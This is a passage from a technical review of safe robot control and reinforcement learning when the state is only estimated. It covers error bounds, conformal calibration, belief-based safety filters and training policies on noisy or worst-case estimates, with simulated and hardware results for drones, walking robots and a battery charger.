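The last assumption excludes worn brakes and an ageing battery. The same group has addressed model errors in other papers, but with the state known exactly.

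In the first simulation, the object stayed within its limits even though the original controller pushed it back and forth at up to the maximum acceleration. The error bound shrank as measurements accumulated, and the envelope shrank with it. However, the tested filter left out a term for how the final margin changes over time, so it was not quite the one in the proof.

The second simulation was a spacecraft that had to keep its rotation below 0.1 radians per second, using at most 0.03 newton metres of torque on each axis. The spacecraft exceeded the limit with an ordinary backup filter but not with the new one. Here the researchers assumed the error bound, which started at 0.02 radians per second, a fifth of the limit, and fell towards 0.003. In both simulations, the optimisation always found an action, so the backup policy never had to take over.

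### Where ε comes from

A worst-case guarantee depends on its error bound, which engineers can obtain in several ways. For a linear machine and a linear estimator, van Wijk and colleagues derive the bound from the equations. One part of it comes from the initial error and decays over time, and another comes from sensor noise and remains. The derivation requires noise with a known maximum, but the Gaussian noise in standard Kalman filter theory has none, so no finite ε covers every possible error.

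A margin of three standard deviations is common. But if a filter runs at 250 steps per second and the errors are independent and normal, the estimate would be too optimistic by more than this margin about once every 3 seconds. Real errors often persist from one step to the next, so such episodes are rarer but longer. The calculated standard deviation can also be far too small, as it was for the battery charger.

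The bound can also come from recorded data, as in the Segway experiment, but a later run may have a larger error than any recorded, especially with different lighting or a faster policy. For a camera with a learned model, Dean and colleagues assume an error bound that falls with the number of training images from similar states. Part of this bound is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so halving that part takes four times as many images. Their theory also gives the largest error the filter can tolerate in each state, which shows where more images are most useful.

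Some errors have no fixed bound. Daş and colleagues note that a position estimate from cameras and inertial sensors becomes less certain between satellite fixes. Rober and colleagues therefore let the bound grow during each run of the four-legged robot on the earlier obstacle course, so the robot kept further from the second obstacle than from the first. They had measured the drift beforehand, but choosing the bound would have been much harder on an unfamiliar surface.

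### What happens beyond the bound, and what the margin costs

When the error exceeds ε, the size of the violation depends on the machine. The robot on the track overshoots by only as much as the error exceeds the bound. The vehicle approaching the wall has less time to correct itself. With a margin for errors of 2 m and 0.5 m/s, it is allowed to travel at 19 m/s at an estimated distance of 40 m. If the distance is really 37 m and the speed 19.5 m/s, it hits the wall at 3.2 m/s even under full braking. Without a margin, it would be allowed to travel at an estimated 20 m/s, and the same errors would cause a collision at 7.1 m/s.

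If ε is set very large to be safe, there may be no action that meets the tightened condition, and the filter then has to use slack, as happened with the strictest setting of the walking robot's learned filter. A very large ε can also make the task impossible. A robot 0.6 m wide with ε = 0.4 m needs an opening of 1.4 m, so it can't use an ordinary doorway. If its position error grows by 18% of the distance travelled and is equally large in every direction, it can no longer pass through a 1.4 m opening after travelling 2.2 m.

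The loss in performance from tightening the limits therefore depends mostly on how much room the system has to avoid them. The quadrotor took about 1% longer because it could fly around a single obstacle in open space. A race car or a battery charger can't avoid its limits as easily, because its best policy stays at the limit for much of the run.

The numerical comparisons above all filtered hand-written controllers, such as one that drives straight to a goal, so none of them tests that case with a learned policy. The theorems apply to any controller that meets their smoothness conditions, but a policy trained for maximum return may push against the tightened limit at nearly every step. If the policy was trained without the margin, the filter may also have to correct it constantly.

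Tightening can reduce performance much more for one limit than for another on the same machine, as with the battery charger. If its voltage sensor is accurate to 10 mV, the filter can hold the reading 10 mV below the cut-off, which adds little charging time. No sensor in the car can supply an error bound for lithium plating, so the bound has to come from a model of the cell and remain valid as the cell ages.

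## Guaranteeing safety with a stated probability

A worst-case margin must cover the largest possible error, but normally distributed errors have no maximum, so any finite margin leaves some risk. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls perfect safety impractical and aims for safety with high probability.

Removing the last of the risk can also reduce performance the most. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide aims for the middle of a 0.9 m doorway, which leaves 15 cm on each side. If its sideways position error is normal with a standard deviation of 5 cm, it hits the frame in about 0.3% of attempts. Reducing that to one in a billion requires about 31 cm on each side, so a filter with that margin would never let the robot through.

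### Acting on a belief

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models the decision problem of a policy that acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible true states. It consists of states, actions, observations and rewards, along with the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and of each observation given the state. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget.

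After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(x′) ∝ P(o | x′) · Σ P(x′ | x, a) b(x), summed over all states x.

The sum predicts where the action has taken the machine, and the first factor gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Suppose a robot has a 20% probability of touching a wall, and its contact sensor gives the wrong reading 1% of the time. If the sensor indicates contact, the probability that the robot is touching the wall rises to 0.198/(0.198 + 0.008), or 96%.

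An estimate x̂ leaves out most of this information. Suppose x̂ places a robot 1 m from a ledge. The belief may put the true distance within 5 cm of that, or it may put it at either 0.2 m or 1.8 m with equal probability. A policy that receives only x̂ has to choose the same action in both cases. A policy that receives the belief can drive on in the first case and, in the second, slow down or look for a landmark. Looking takes time, but a narrower belief lets the robot drive faster afterwards.

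The drawback is that planning in a POMDP is intractable in general, even with a known model, and learning a near-optimal policy can take exponentially many samples in the worst case, as Zaccaria and colleagues point out. Practical methods therefore simplify the belief or use it for only part of the controller.

### How risk adds up over a run

A *chance constraint* requires P(h(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted risk. If the belief about the distance to a limit is normal, the estimated distance must be at least a fixed number of standard deviations:

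| Margin in standard deviations | Risk at each step | Chance of a violation in 1,000 independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 2.326 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 4.265 | 0.001% | 1% |

This margin grows as the belief becomes more uncertain. With a fixed margin of 0.4 m, the robot on the track could move at 0.6 m/s when it estimates that it is 1 m from its limit. With a 1% chance constraint, it may move at 0.77 m/s if the estimate's standard deviation is 0.1 m, but only at 0.30 m/s if the standard deviation is 0.3 m.

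The last column of the table assumes that the machine stays exactly at its margin and that errors are independent from step to step. With a risk of 0.1% per step, an error that changes only every 50 steps gives the run 20 independent chances of a violation, which lowers the risk for the run from 63% to 2%. If the error stays constant for the whole run, the risk is 0.1%.

An engineer who doesn't know the correlation can divide the permitted risk by the number of steps, as in the earlier charging example, but this can be more cautious than necessary. For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, it requires a margin of 4.265 standard deviations, when 2.326 would be enough for a constant error. It also relies on the far tail of the distribution, where there is little data to check whether the errors are normal.

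A chance constraint is only as reliable as the belief about the state used to compute it. For the battery charger, if the safety margin for 1% risk were based on the filter's calculated uncertainty, it would be only about an eighth of the typical estimation error.

### Error bounds from recorded runs

*Conformal prediction* sets a bound from recorded errors without needing a formula for their distribution. Suppose an engineer records 99 errors, sorts them and uses the 95th smallest as the bound. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the bound with at least 95% probability. For K recorded errors and a risk δ, the bound is the error with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

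The rule requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent errors from the same distribution are exchangeable, but errors from a sunny day and a new error at night generally are not.

According to Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, the method needs data on at least (1 − δ)/δ errors to give a finite bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. That is 19 errors for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. In their simulated example of a robot with noisy location sensors, bounds designed for 95% covered between 94.7% and 96.3% of new errors.

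These percentages are averages over many calibration sets, but an engineer usually has only one. If the bound is the 95th smallest of 99 errors, its true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and is below 91% for about one set in 20. A stricter version guarantees the coverage with a chosen confidence over the calibration data. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the simplest correction that Lindemann and colleagues describe needs more than 600 errors. An exact calculation needs only 59, using the largest error as the bound.

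The guarantee also averages over situations. If 5% of runs pass through a dark tunnel and the error exceeds the bound in every one of them, the 95% guarantee still holds.

For control, each calibration score should be the largest error in a whole run. A bound that covers 95% of errors at single steps can fail somewhere in nearly every long run, and errors at different steps are often not exchangeable because odometry drifts further as a robot walks. If a run's errors are 2, 9 and 4 cm, its score is 9 cm. The 95th smallest score from 99 runs then bounds the error at every recorded step of a new run with 95% probability, however strongly the errors within a run depend on each other. But 99 runs of 1,000 steps provide only 99 scores, and the bound is larger than one for single steps.

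### When a new policy changes the errors

Calibrating a safety filter is circular because a policy affects its own estimation errors. A new error bound changes the filter, which changes the machine's path, and the new path can produce different errors.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example involving model errors, though estimation errors can create the same circular problem. A machine has to keep x above zero. Its model is dx/dt = u, but in reality dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so every action moves x in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. The calibration policy always uses u = −0.3, which increases x, so every run is safe. In 90% of these two-second runs, the model error stays below 1.34. A barrier filter with that margin and k = 0.5 requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x, which makes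 the action positive and drives x below zero in every run.

The remedy recalibrates after each change and adds an allowance for how much the change can raise the error. Suppose a filter with a margin of 1.0 produces runs with a calibrated error of 0.8, and each change of 0.1 in the margin can raise the error by up to 0.03. Lowering the margin to 0.8 would be unsafe because the error could rise to 0.86. The method instead lowers the margin to 0.846, which is just enough to cover the largest error possible after that change. How much a change can raise the error is difficult to calculate, and the general bound on the increase grows exponentially with the length of the run.

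The researchers tested this on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 obstacles and aimed for 90% coverage. A bound from the first calibration covered the error in only 66.8% of later runs. Recalibrating without an allowance raised coverage to 87.2%, and the full method raised it to 99.8%. Every run was safe with all three methods, so here the other sources of caution made up for the failed bounds.

People can react to a new policy too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks differently when a robot changes its safety distance. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe. Other methods adjust the bound continually during operation, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one such method guarantees coverage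 only as a long-run average. In reinforcement learning, every training update changes the policy, so the simplest precaution is to calibrate the finished policy with its filter running.

### A barrier function for the estimate

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, turn a conformal bound into a guarantee for the true state. Their method has five steps:

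1. Record the largest estimation error in each of many runs, and compute the bound q for a chosen risk δ.
2. Extend q to the moments between samples, using a limit on how fast the error can grow.
3. Replace h with a tightened version, the smallest value of h within that distance of the estimate.
4. For each estimate on a grid, compute the lowest tightened value over the remaining time if the controller takes the best permitted actions against the worst disturbances.
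5. During operation, use the result as a barrier function and choose the permitted action closest to the controller's choice.

If the vehicle approaching a wall had exact measurements and enough time to stop, the fourth step would give the distance left after full braking. The full method weights later values by a growing exponential factor, which gives the result the form of a barrier condition. Because the calculation includes the action bounds, a suitable action exists wherever the result is positive and smooth.

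The calculation follows the motion of the estimate, which the controller knows, and treats sensor corrections as disturbances. If the true state and the estimate start in their safe sets and the filter always finds a suitable action, the theorem guarantees that the true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because the filter keeps the tightened value positive at the estimate and, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true state is close enough to the estimate for h to be positive at the true state too.

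The main assumptions are these:

- The calibration runs are exchangeable with the real one, so they use the same controller and filter.
- The true state is available during calibration.
- The machine's model is known, and disturbances and sensor noise have known maxima.
- There are valid limits on the error's growth between samples and on how strongly sensor errors move the estimate.

The method therefore replaces only one worst-case bound with a probability. Normally distributed sensor noise would still violate the assumptions.

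Jahanshahi and Chen tested the filter on a simulated object that moves in a plane past round obstacles of radius 2. The controller set the acceleration, and the sensors measured only position, with an error of up to 0.1 in each direction. With 500 calibration runs and a permitted risk of 5%, they obtained an error bound of 0.0742, less than 4% of an obstacle's radius. In the run they show, the object passes between two obstacles and reaches its goal. They report that safety exceeded 95% but give no exact violation rate.

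The test leaves out some of the hardest problems. The action changes the true and estimated speeds equally, so it cancels out of the error, and changing the filter cannot invalidate the bound. The estimator also never uses measurements to correct its speed estimate. The calibration runs used random disturbances, which largely average out. A steady push at the maximum permitted strength would violate exchangeability and produce an error of about 0.55 after five seconds, more than seven times the bound.

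The limit on the error's growth, 0.0146 per second, also looks too low, since the disturbances alone can change the speed error by 0.14 per second. This matters little here because the samples are only 0.02 seconds apart, so even a limit of 0.5 per second would add just 0.01 to the bound.

Scaling to machines with more state variables is a bigger obstacle. With 50 grid points per variable, this four-variable example needs about 6 million points, and a 12-variable quadrotor would need more than 10²⁰.

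### Gathering information before taking risks

When a robot's state is uncertain, a filter can keep it safe by holding it still, but the robot then never reaches its goal. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) addresses this with a controller that also reduces uncertainty. The belief is represented by thousands of *particles*, each a possible true state. Between measurements, every particle moves according to the robot's model. After a measurement, the program resamples the particles so that those that fit the reading become more numerous.

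The controller has three parts. A simple controller steers the average particle towards the goal. An information-gathering controller changes that action when the belief is too wide. It uses a *control Lyapunov function*, a function that is positive while the belief is too wide and that some action can always lower on average. The safety filter then corrects the resulting action.

Vahs and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can supply such a function. If the robot receives a negative reward at every step until it has located itself, the negative of the optimal value function has the required property, within a limited range of values. They train a network to approximate this function, using a reward that falls as the belief widens, but the proof does not cover the approximation. In a small test with two particles, the function fell as required in 98% of sampled beliefs, and the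 robot still located itself in every simulated run.

For each particle, the safety filter records the lowest value of h since the last measurement. It ranks the particles by this value and imposes a barrier condition on the safest ones. With 1,000 particles and a 99% target, it protects 991 and ignores the other nine. The theorem states that if the filter always finds an action, the true state stays safe between two measurements with at least the target probability. Over M such intervals, the bound is

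P(safe throughout) ≥ (1 − δ)^M.

This requires the particles to be independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true when their number is finite. The noisy machine must also have a valid barrier function when its state is known. Finally, a new measurement must never turn an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues did not observe this, but a surprising reading could concentrate the particles in the unsafe area.

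Two tasks were simulated 100 times each. In the first, a robot that moves along a line starts at an unknown position and gets its best measurements right beside the unsafe area. In the second, a robot that moves in two dimensions measures only its distance from an antenna.

| Controller | Line: unsafe runs | Line: reached goal safely | Antenna: unsafe runs | Antenna: reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
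| Goal controller only | 0% | 51% | 63% | 33% |
| With safety filter | 0% | 51% | 2% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 97% | 3% | 59% | 40% |
| All three parts | 0% | 99% | 2% | 95% |
| Tree search with a cost limit | 21% | 56% | 1% | 0% |

The antenna task shows why the robot needs both the filter and information gathering. The filter alone prevented nearly all violations but left the robot stuck, while information gathering alone took it through the unsafe area. The last row shows the better of two existing planners, at its shorter time step. These planners limit expected cost rather than the probability of a violation, so the comparison is not quite even. Zero violations in 100 runs rule out only violation rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

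In a third task, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. It would not move at a 99% safety target because its initial belief was too wide, so the researchers lowered the target to 90% per interval. A ten-second run has 50 measurements, so the theorem guarantees only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, probability that the whole run is safe. The measured results were far better, with 3% to 13% of runs unsafe. Guaranteeing 95% for the whole run would require about 99.9% per interval, and the robot presumably would not have moved at that target either.

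In this task, the robot had to travel farther to gather more information. When the controller had to reduce uncertainty quickly, the robot travelled 7.2 m on average and 3% of runs were unsafe. With a weaker requirement, it travelled 4.2 m on average, but 12% of runs were unsafe, although the filter's target was the same.

Vahs and colleagues also tested the controller on a real platform that floats on air bearings. The platform had to find its position by detecting impacts with the walls, although a motion-capture system supplied its speed with added noise. The information-gathering function came entirely from simulation. The filter used 8,000 particles and ran 50 times per second. In one run, the platform bumped into the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor and then bumped into another wall to confirm its position before reaching the goal. The paper describes three hardware runs,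 which are too few to estimate a violation rate.

The information-gathering controller and the filter can also conflict, for example when the only useful measurement lies beyond an unsafe area, and the robot then stops. If it gains no information for one second, the controller switches to the most informative direction. This switch freed the robot in the example shown but is not guaranteed to work.

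### Learning under a budget without seeing the state

These methods check actions during operation. Zaccaria and colleagues instead train the policy to meet a budget, using the short memory of observations and actions described earlier. Their algorithm treats each possible memory as a state in an ordinary constrained problem, which it solves with a Lagrange multiplier.

They give what they believe are the first bounds in this setting on both lost reward and constraint violation after a finite amount of training. Part of each bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it. The rest depends on the length of the memory and the accuracy of the value estimates.

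Lowering the training budget by δ (here the error in cost from the short memory, not a risk) works only if some policy has a cost more than 2δ below the original budget. In the earlier example with a memory of 15 steps, δ is 0.61, so that policy's cost must be more than 1.22 below the budget. In a 7 × 7 grid world, lost reward and violations both fell towards zero during training, and they got closer to zero with a longer memory. The main experiment used exact values for each policy, which would not be available on a real machine.

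*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) aims to keep every policy safe during training as well. Its shield tracks the set of states that are still possible and removes unsafe actions from the policy's choices. The set doesn't record how likely each state is, so a state with a one-in-a-million chance can rule out an action just as a likely one can. If the noise is normally distributed, every state remains possible, and the shield may block every action.

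## Training the policy on erroneous estimates

The methods in the last two sections need an error bound, calibration runs or a model of how likely each state is. A simpler approach is to include realistic estimation errors in training and let the policy learn how large a safety margin it needs. The finished controller is just an estimator and a network, and it needs no error bound, model of the machine or optimisation at every step.

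Suppose a robot has to stop as close to a wall as it can. Each metre left between it and the wall has a penalty of 1, and touching the wall has a penalty of 100. If the policy sees the exact distance, the best policy stops just short of the wall. If the estimates in training have normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the best policy stops when the estimated distance is 35 cm, where the risk of contact is 0.03%. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, it stops at an estimated 65 cm. No engineer has to choose these margins, and the policy can learn a different one for each situation.

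However, a learned margin fits only the errors that occurred in training. If the robot's sensor also reads 30 cm too far, the policy trained with 10 cm errors touches the wall in 32% of attempts. As with any reward penalty, the weights in the reward determine how much risk the policy takes.

### Adding random noise

*Noise injection* adds random numbers to the true state in a simulator before the policy receives it. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 for position and velocity and 0.002 for orientation and rotation rate. If position is in metres, its noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm. Such noise prepares a policy for sensor jitter but not for odometry that drifts by half a metre.

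Noise can also prevent a policy from learning its task. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated robots for a million steps each. Even mild observation noise greatly reduced performance on the two harder tasks, making a four-legged robot run and making a humanoid walk. The results confirm a finding by Glossop and colleagues (2022) that noise during training does more harm than the same noise at deployment. In the earlier cart-pole experiments, policies trained with observation noise did worse at every test noise level than policies trained without it.

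That result counts against this approach, although both studies measured task performance, not safety. One possible cause is that a network trained on noisy early data gradually loses its ability to learn from later data. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore reset the network's weights every 200,000 steps. Resetting improved performance on both harder tasks, and its overall advantage grew with the noise, but it no longer helped the humanoid at the highest noise level. Another option is to train on exact states first and introduce errors later.

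Noise injection also does not prove how much error the policy will tolerate. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025) describes a learned controller for the gravitational wave observatory LIGO. Its developers trained it with random noise and varied simulator settings, but say they have no mathematical predictors of its robustness. Before using it on the real instrument, they tested it in simulation under conditions outside its training range, including up to ten times the usual seismic noise and delays of up to 50 control steps.

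### Reproducing the errors of a real estimator

Real estimators produce bias, lag and correlated errors as well as random noise. Engineers can reproduce these by running the actual estimator inside the simulator or by recording its errors on the real machine. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, used recorded errors for Swift, a racing drone:

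1. They trained a policy in simulation and flew it on the real track, using exact positions from a motion-capture system.
2. During these flights, they also recorded the estimates that the drone computed from its own camera and motion sensors.
3. They fitted a statistical model to the differences between the estimates and the true positions.
4. They added this model to the simulator, together with corrections to the simulated flight dynamics, and continued training.

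Swift then flew with only its onboard sensors and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Kaufmann and colleagues call the recorded error models instrumental in moving the policy from simulation to the real drone. But Swift lost four of the other ten races because it collided with a gate. The error model is also specific to the track, the drone and its sensors, and collecting the data required a motion-capture system. Retraining the policy can change the errors, as with calibrated error bounds.

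Another racing drone succeeded without this step. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that beat three human world champions in April 2025, although its policy assumes a perfect state estimate. They varied the simulated drone's physical properties widely in training, often by 40% or 50%, and put much of their effort into the estimator. One of their fastest policies crashed in two of seven flights, both times because the acceleration exceeded the sensor's range and corrupted the estimate. They changed the estimator to use predicted accelerations whenever this happened, and the next three flights succeeded.

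MonoRace also shows that a simulator can be a poor guide to safety. The drone's simulated lap times matched the real ones well, but its simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator did not reproduce the estimation errors accurately.

A good estimator sometimes makes retraining the policy unnecessary. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a controller for a simulated fluid flow received noisy sensor readings. The researchers left the controller unchanged and added an estimator that gives each new reading a weight of one tenth and its own prediction a weight of nine tenths. The average cost was 74.9, compared with 71.9 for a matched TD3 policy, a difference within the 10% margin the researchers had set in advance. However, the estimator contains a model of the system that was fitted to noise-free data.

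### Policies with memory

A single estimate is not enough to determine whether the sensor is drifting or the ball has been out of view for a second. A policy with memory can often infer this from past estimates and actions, and so does some of the estimation itself. It can either take the last few estimates and actions as inputs or use a *recurrent* network, which carries an internal state from step to step.

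In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, the small humanoid robot from the introduction learned to score goals this way. It trained on the real field with its own estimates, so nobody had to model the errors. Its recurrent network predicted the ball's motion at every step but corrected the prediction only when the ball was in the camera's view. To train the network to predict without seeing the ball, the training program also hid the ball in parts of the recorded data for 6 to 36 steps. After 30 minutes of experience, the robot scored in every test, while a policy without memory never scored.

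The program computed the reward from the same estimates, so estimation errors could distort the reward too. To limit this, it rewarded progress only while the ball was continuously in view. The researchers also counted real goals separately from estimated ones, because a wrong ball position could register as a goal.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that memory leads to good estimates only if the history contains informative measurements and training teaches the policy to use them. The soccer robot's results support this, because its network succeeded more often in simulation than a standard recurrent policy. In *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), a racing drone's network learns to reconstruct the true state, which is available only in the simulator. Engineers can then read the network's state estimate during flight, which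 is harder with an ordinary recurrent policy.

A policy with memory that is trained on random noise may still fail when the error is constant. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to fit two objects together, such as a plunger into a syringe. A camera estimates the objects' positions, and the fingers often block its view. They trained the policy with random position noise that had a standard deviation of 1 cm, and its performance in simulation stayed above 60% with 3 cm of random noise. But in the syringe task, a large enough constant offset made the policy perform worse than one that received no object positions and relied only on the hand's joint angles.

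### A battery charger trained on estimated health

The battery charger of Yuan and colleagues combines an estimator in the training loop with a reward that depends on the estimate. Unlike Park and colleagues' policies, which had no information about ageing, it receives an estimate of the cell's health, with random errors of 2% or 5%. At each step, the reward is

r = −2|0.8 − charge| − 5·(excess voltage) − 0.55(I/5)^1.5 − 0.05ρ − 0.15|change in I|,

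where I is the current in amperes. The excess voltage is measured from a threshold that depends on the estimated health. The number ρ compares the recent loss of health with a normal rate and lies between −1 and 3.

With these weights, the penalty is 1.33 per step for a current of 9 A and 1.2 for the distance from the target at the start of the charge. Exceeding the voltage threshold by 0.1 V adds only 0.5, and the health trend can never add more than 0.15. The 10 A limit and the 4.5 V cut-off still apply.

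The researchers measured lifetime in equivalent full cycles, the total charge supplied before health falls to 80%, divided by the capacity of a new cell. All these results are for 2% noise. The partial reward contains only the terms for charge and excess voltage.

| Charger | Minutes per charge | Lifetime (cycles) | Change from standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 9 A, then a constant 4.13 V | 26.2 | 902 | – |
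| Fixed schedule: 9 A, 7 A, then 4 A | 26.9 | 1,074 | +19.1% |
| Learned, raw estimates, partial reward | 24.9 | 679 | −24.7% |
| Learned, smoothed estimates, partial reward | 24.8 | 1,017 | +12.7% |
| Learned, smoothed estimates, full reward | 26.0 | 1,096 | +21.4% |
| Learned, Kalman filter, full reward | 26.0 | 1,071 | +18.7% |

Training on unfiltered errors was harmful. The raw estimates disturbed the policy's input and randomly shifted the voltage threshold in the reward. Smoothing the estimates added 338 cycles with the same reward.

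However, each learned result in the table comes from a single trained policy. When Yuan and colleagues trained the Kalman version five times, it averaged 1,018 cycles, about 13% more than the standard charger, with a standard deviation of 92. The benefit of smoothing is more than three times that standard deviation, so it is probably real, but the 79-cycle difference between the partial and full rewards could easily be due to chance.

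The fixed schedule is a more serious challenge to the method. It uses no health estimate or learning, yet it lasted 56 cycles longer than the average of the five policies, with almost the same charging time. The best learned policy beat it by only 2%.

To find out what each reward term contributes, the researchers removed one term at a time and trained three policies with the Kalman filter for each version of the reward. A lower overpotential means a higher risk of lithium plating.

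| Reward | Lifetime (cycles) | Minutes per charge | Highest voltage (V) | Lowest overpotential (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,037 ± 96 | 26.9 | 4.26 | −0.120 |
| Without excess voltage | 1,011 ± 166 | 26.5 | 4.29 | −0.139 |
| Without high current and health trend | 913 ± 50 | 22.3 | 4.26 | −0.121 |
| Without changes in current | 1,138 ± 93 | 28.3 | 4.21 | −0.099 |

Without the charge term, no policy reached 80%. Removing the terms for high current and health trend made charging 17% faster but shortened the cell's life by 12%. Most of that effect probably comes from the current penalty, which doesn't use the health estimate. Removing the penalty for changes in current improved lifetime and overpotential, though charging took slightly longer and the current varied more.

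The Kalman filter is another reason to doubt that the policy depends on accurate health readings. Because its gain is very small, as described earlier, its estimate lags the cell's actual health by roughly 40 charges at 2% noise and about 100 at 5%, so it is more biased at the higher noise level.

Cells lasted an average of 1,129 cycles under the five policies trained with 5% noise, 111 more than under those trained with 2%, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.056). This result does not show that noise is harmless or helpful, because the filter removes nearly all of the noise in both cases, and the higher bias lowers the voltage threshold during training, which may make the policy more cautious.

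Yuan and colleagues also tested the finished policies with errors that persisted from reading to reading, a bias of +1% and only one health update per charge. Lifetimes fell by about 1%. This small drop is encouraging because the policies tend to charge healthier cells faster, so an estimate that is too high should shorten the cell's life. A larger bias could have a stronger effect.

The tests leave out several errors that a real charger would have. The policy received the exact state of charge, and the simulated temperature was constant. The voltage thresholds came from the simulated cell. The researchers' laboratory measurements used a different type of cell and confirmed only that the threshold rises with age, so a real charger would need a new calibration.

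The policy did not prevent plating, and its designers had not promised that it would. Plating becomes likely once the overpotential is negative, and the lowest overpotential in each charge averaged −0.082 V over the cell's life, compared with −0.102 V for the standard charger. By the end of its life, the cell had lost 0.89 Ah to plating, almost as much as with the standard charger. The losses were similar partly because both tests ended when the cell had lost about 1 Ah in total, but the cell took more cycles to reach that point with the learned policy.

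### Training against worst-case errors

Random noise rarely produces the most dangerous error at the most dangerous moment. Worst-case training searches for such errors within a chosen limit ε and trains the policy on them. It still needs an error bound during training, but not at run time.

The main early study is the one by Liu and colleagues, whose simulated robots broke their limits for much of the run under small worst-case errors. Besides the loose bound for a whole run, their theory bounds how much expected cost a single wrong observation can add:

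added cost ≤ 2Lε(p·C + γC/(1 − γ)).

Here L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its input, C is the largest cost per step, and p is the highest probability that any action leads directly to an unsafe state. With γ = 0.99, C = 1 and Lε = 0.01, one wrong observation can add a cost of about 2. Staying away from unsafe states lowers p, but this barely changes the bound because p·C is at most 1 and the other term in the bracket is 99. To lower the bound much, engineers have to make the policy less sensitive to its input or reduce the errors.

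During training, Liu and colleagues replaced the true state at each step with a nearby false one that was especially harmful to the current policy. They then trained the policy on the resulting runs with the same algorithm as before, again with a budget of 5. They increased ε gradually because strong errors at the start would have kept the policy from exploring.

The table compares this with ordinary training and with random noise. The errors maximised the cost during training but the reward in these tests, so the policies also faced a kind of error they had not trained on.

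| Task | Cost: ordinary training | Cost: random-noise training | Cost: worst-case training | Return lost without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 184 | 184 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone, running | 79 | 33 | 13 | 24% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 121 | 81 | 5 | 12% |
| Car, circling | 89 | 95 | 9 | 40% |

Training with random noise did not protect the cars. For the drone, it almost eliminated violations under errors that maximised cost, but the cost rose from 2 to 31 under errors that changed the action in risky states. Worst-case training was much safer on every task, although three of the four policies still exceeded the budget.

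The last column compares the returns of worst-case and ordinary training when the observations are exact. The circling car lost the most return, probably because it earns more reward closer to a circle that is larger than the safe area, so any extra caution reduces its return throughout the run.

In theory, a policy that meets its budget under the most costly errors also meets it under every other error up to ε. But the program only approximates the most costly errors, so a good test result does not rule out a worse one. Liu and colleagues add that the method takes a lot of computation and may be unstable on complex problems.

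Their errors could also change freely from one step to the next, while real errors often build up. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) limited how much the error can change at each step and let this limit grow during the run. They also trained a network to estimate the highest cost such errors could lead to, and applied the budget to that estimate. In two tasks with a simulated ball, the accumulating errors led to average costs of 25 and 29 after Liu's training, but 4 and 2 after the new training. In two tasks with a car, the methods differed little.

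The new policies lost 7% to 17% of their return without errors. They were also less safe than Liu's on all four tasks under the errors Liu's policies had trained on. Each method therefore protected best against the kind of error it was designed for, so engineers need to know what errors their estimator makes before choosing a method.

Researchers also disagree about whether a smoothness penalty works better than worst-case training. The penalty discourages the policy from changing its action when its input changes slightly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it cut the running car's cost from 184 to about 12 but did not protect the four-legged robot. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found that a smoothness penalty reduced the cost of harmful errors, while worst-case training gave inconsistent protection.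 The two studies used different kinds of errors, which may explain the conflicting results.

A certificate can replace some of this testing. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) adds normal noise of known size to the policy's observations. Small errors then change the probabilities of the policy's actions only slightly, so the researchers can calculate a minimum performance for all errors up to a limit. This limit applies to the combined errors of the whole run. If they are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a constant error over 1,000 steps uses about 32 times as much of the limit as the same error at one step.

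### Designing the estimator and the policy together

These methods all take the estimator as given or have a network learn one. Mahmud, Abudia and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Controller for Output Feedback Linear Systems using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead design the estimator and the policy around the same safety limits. Their policy learns while the machine is running, so it has to be safe from the start.

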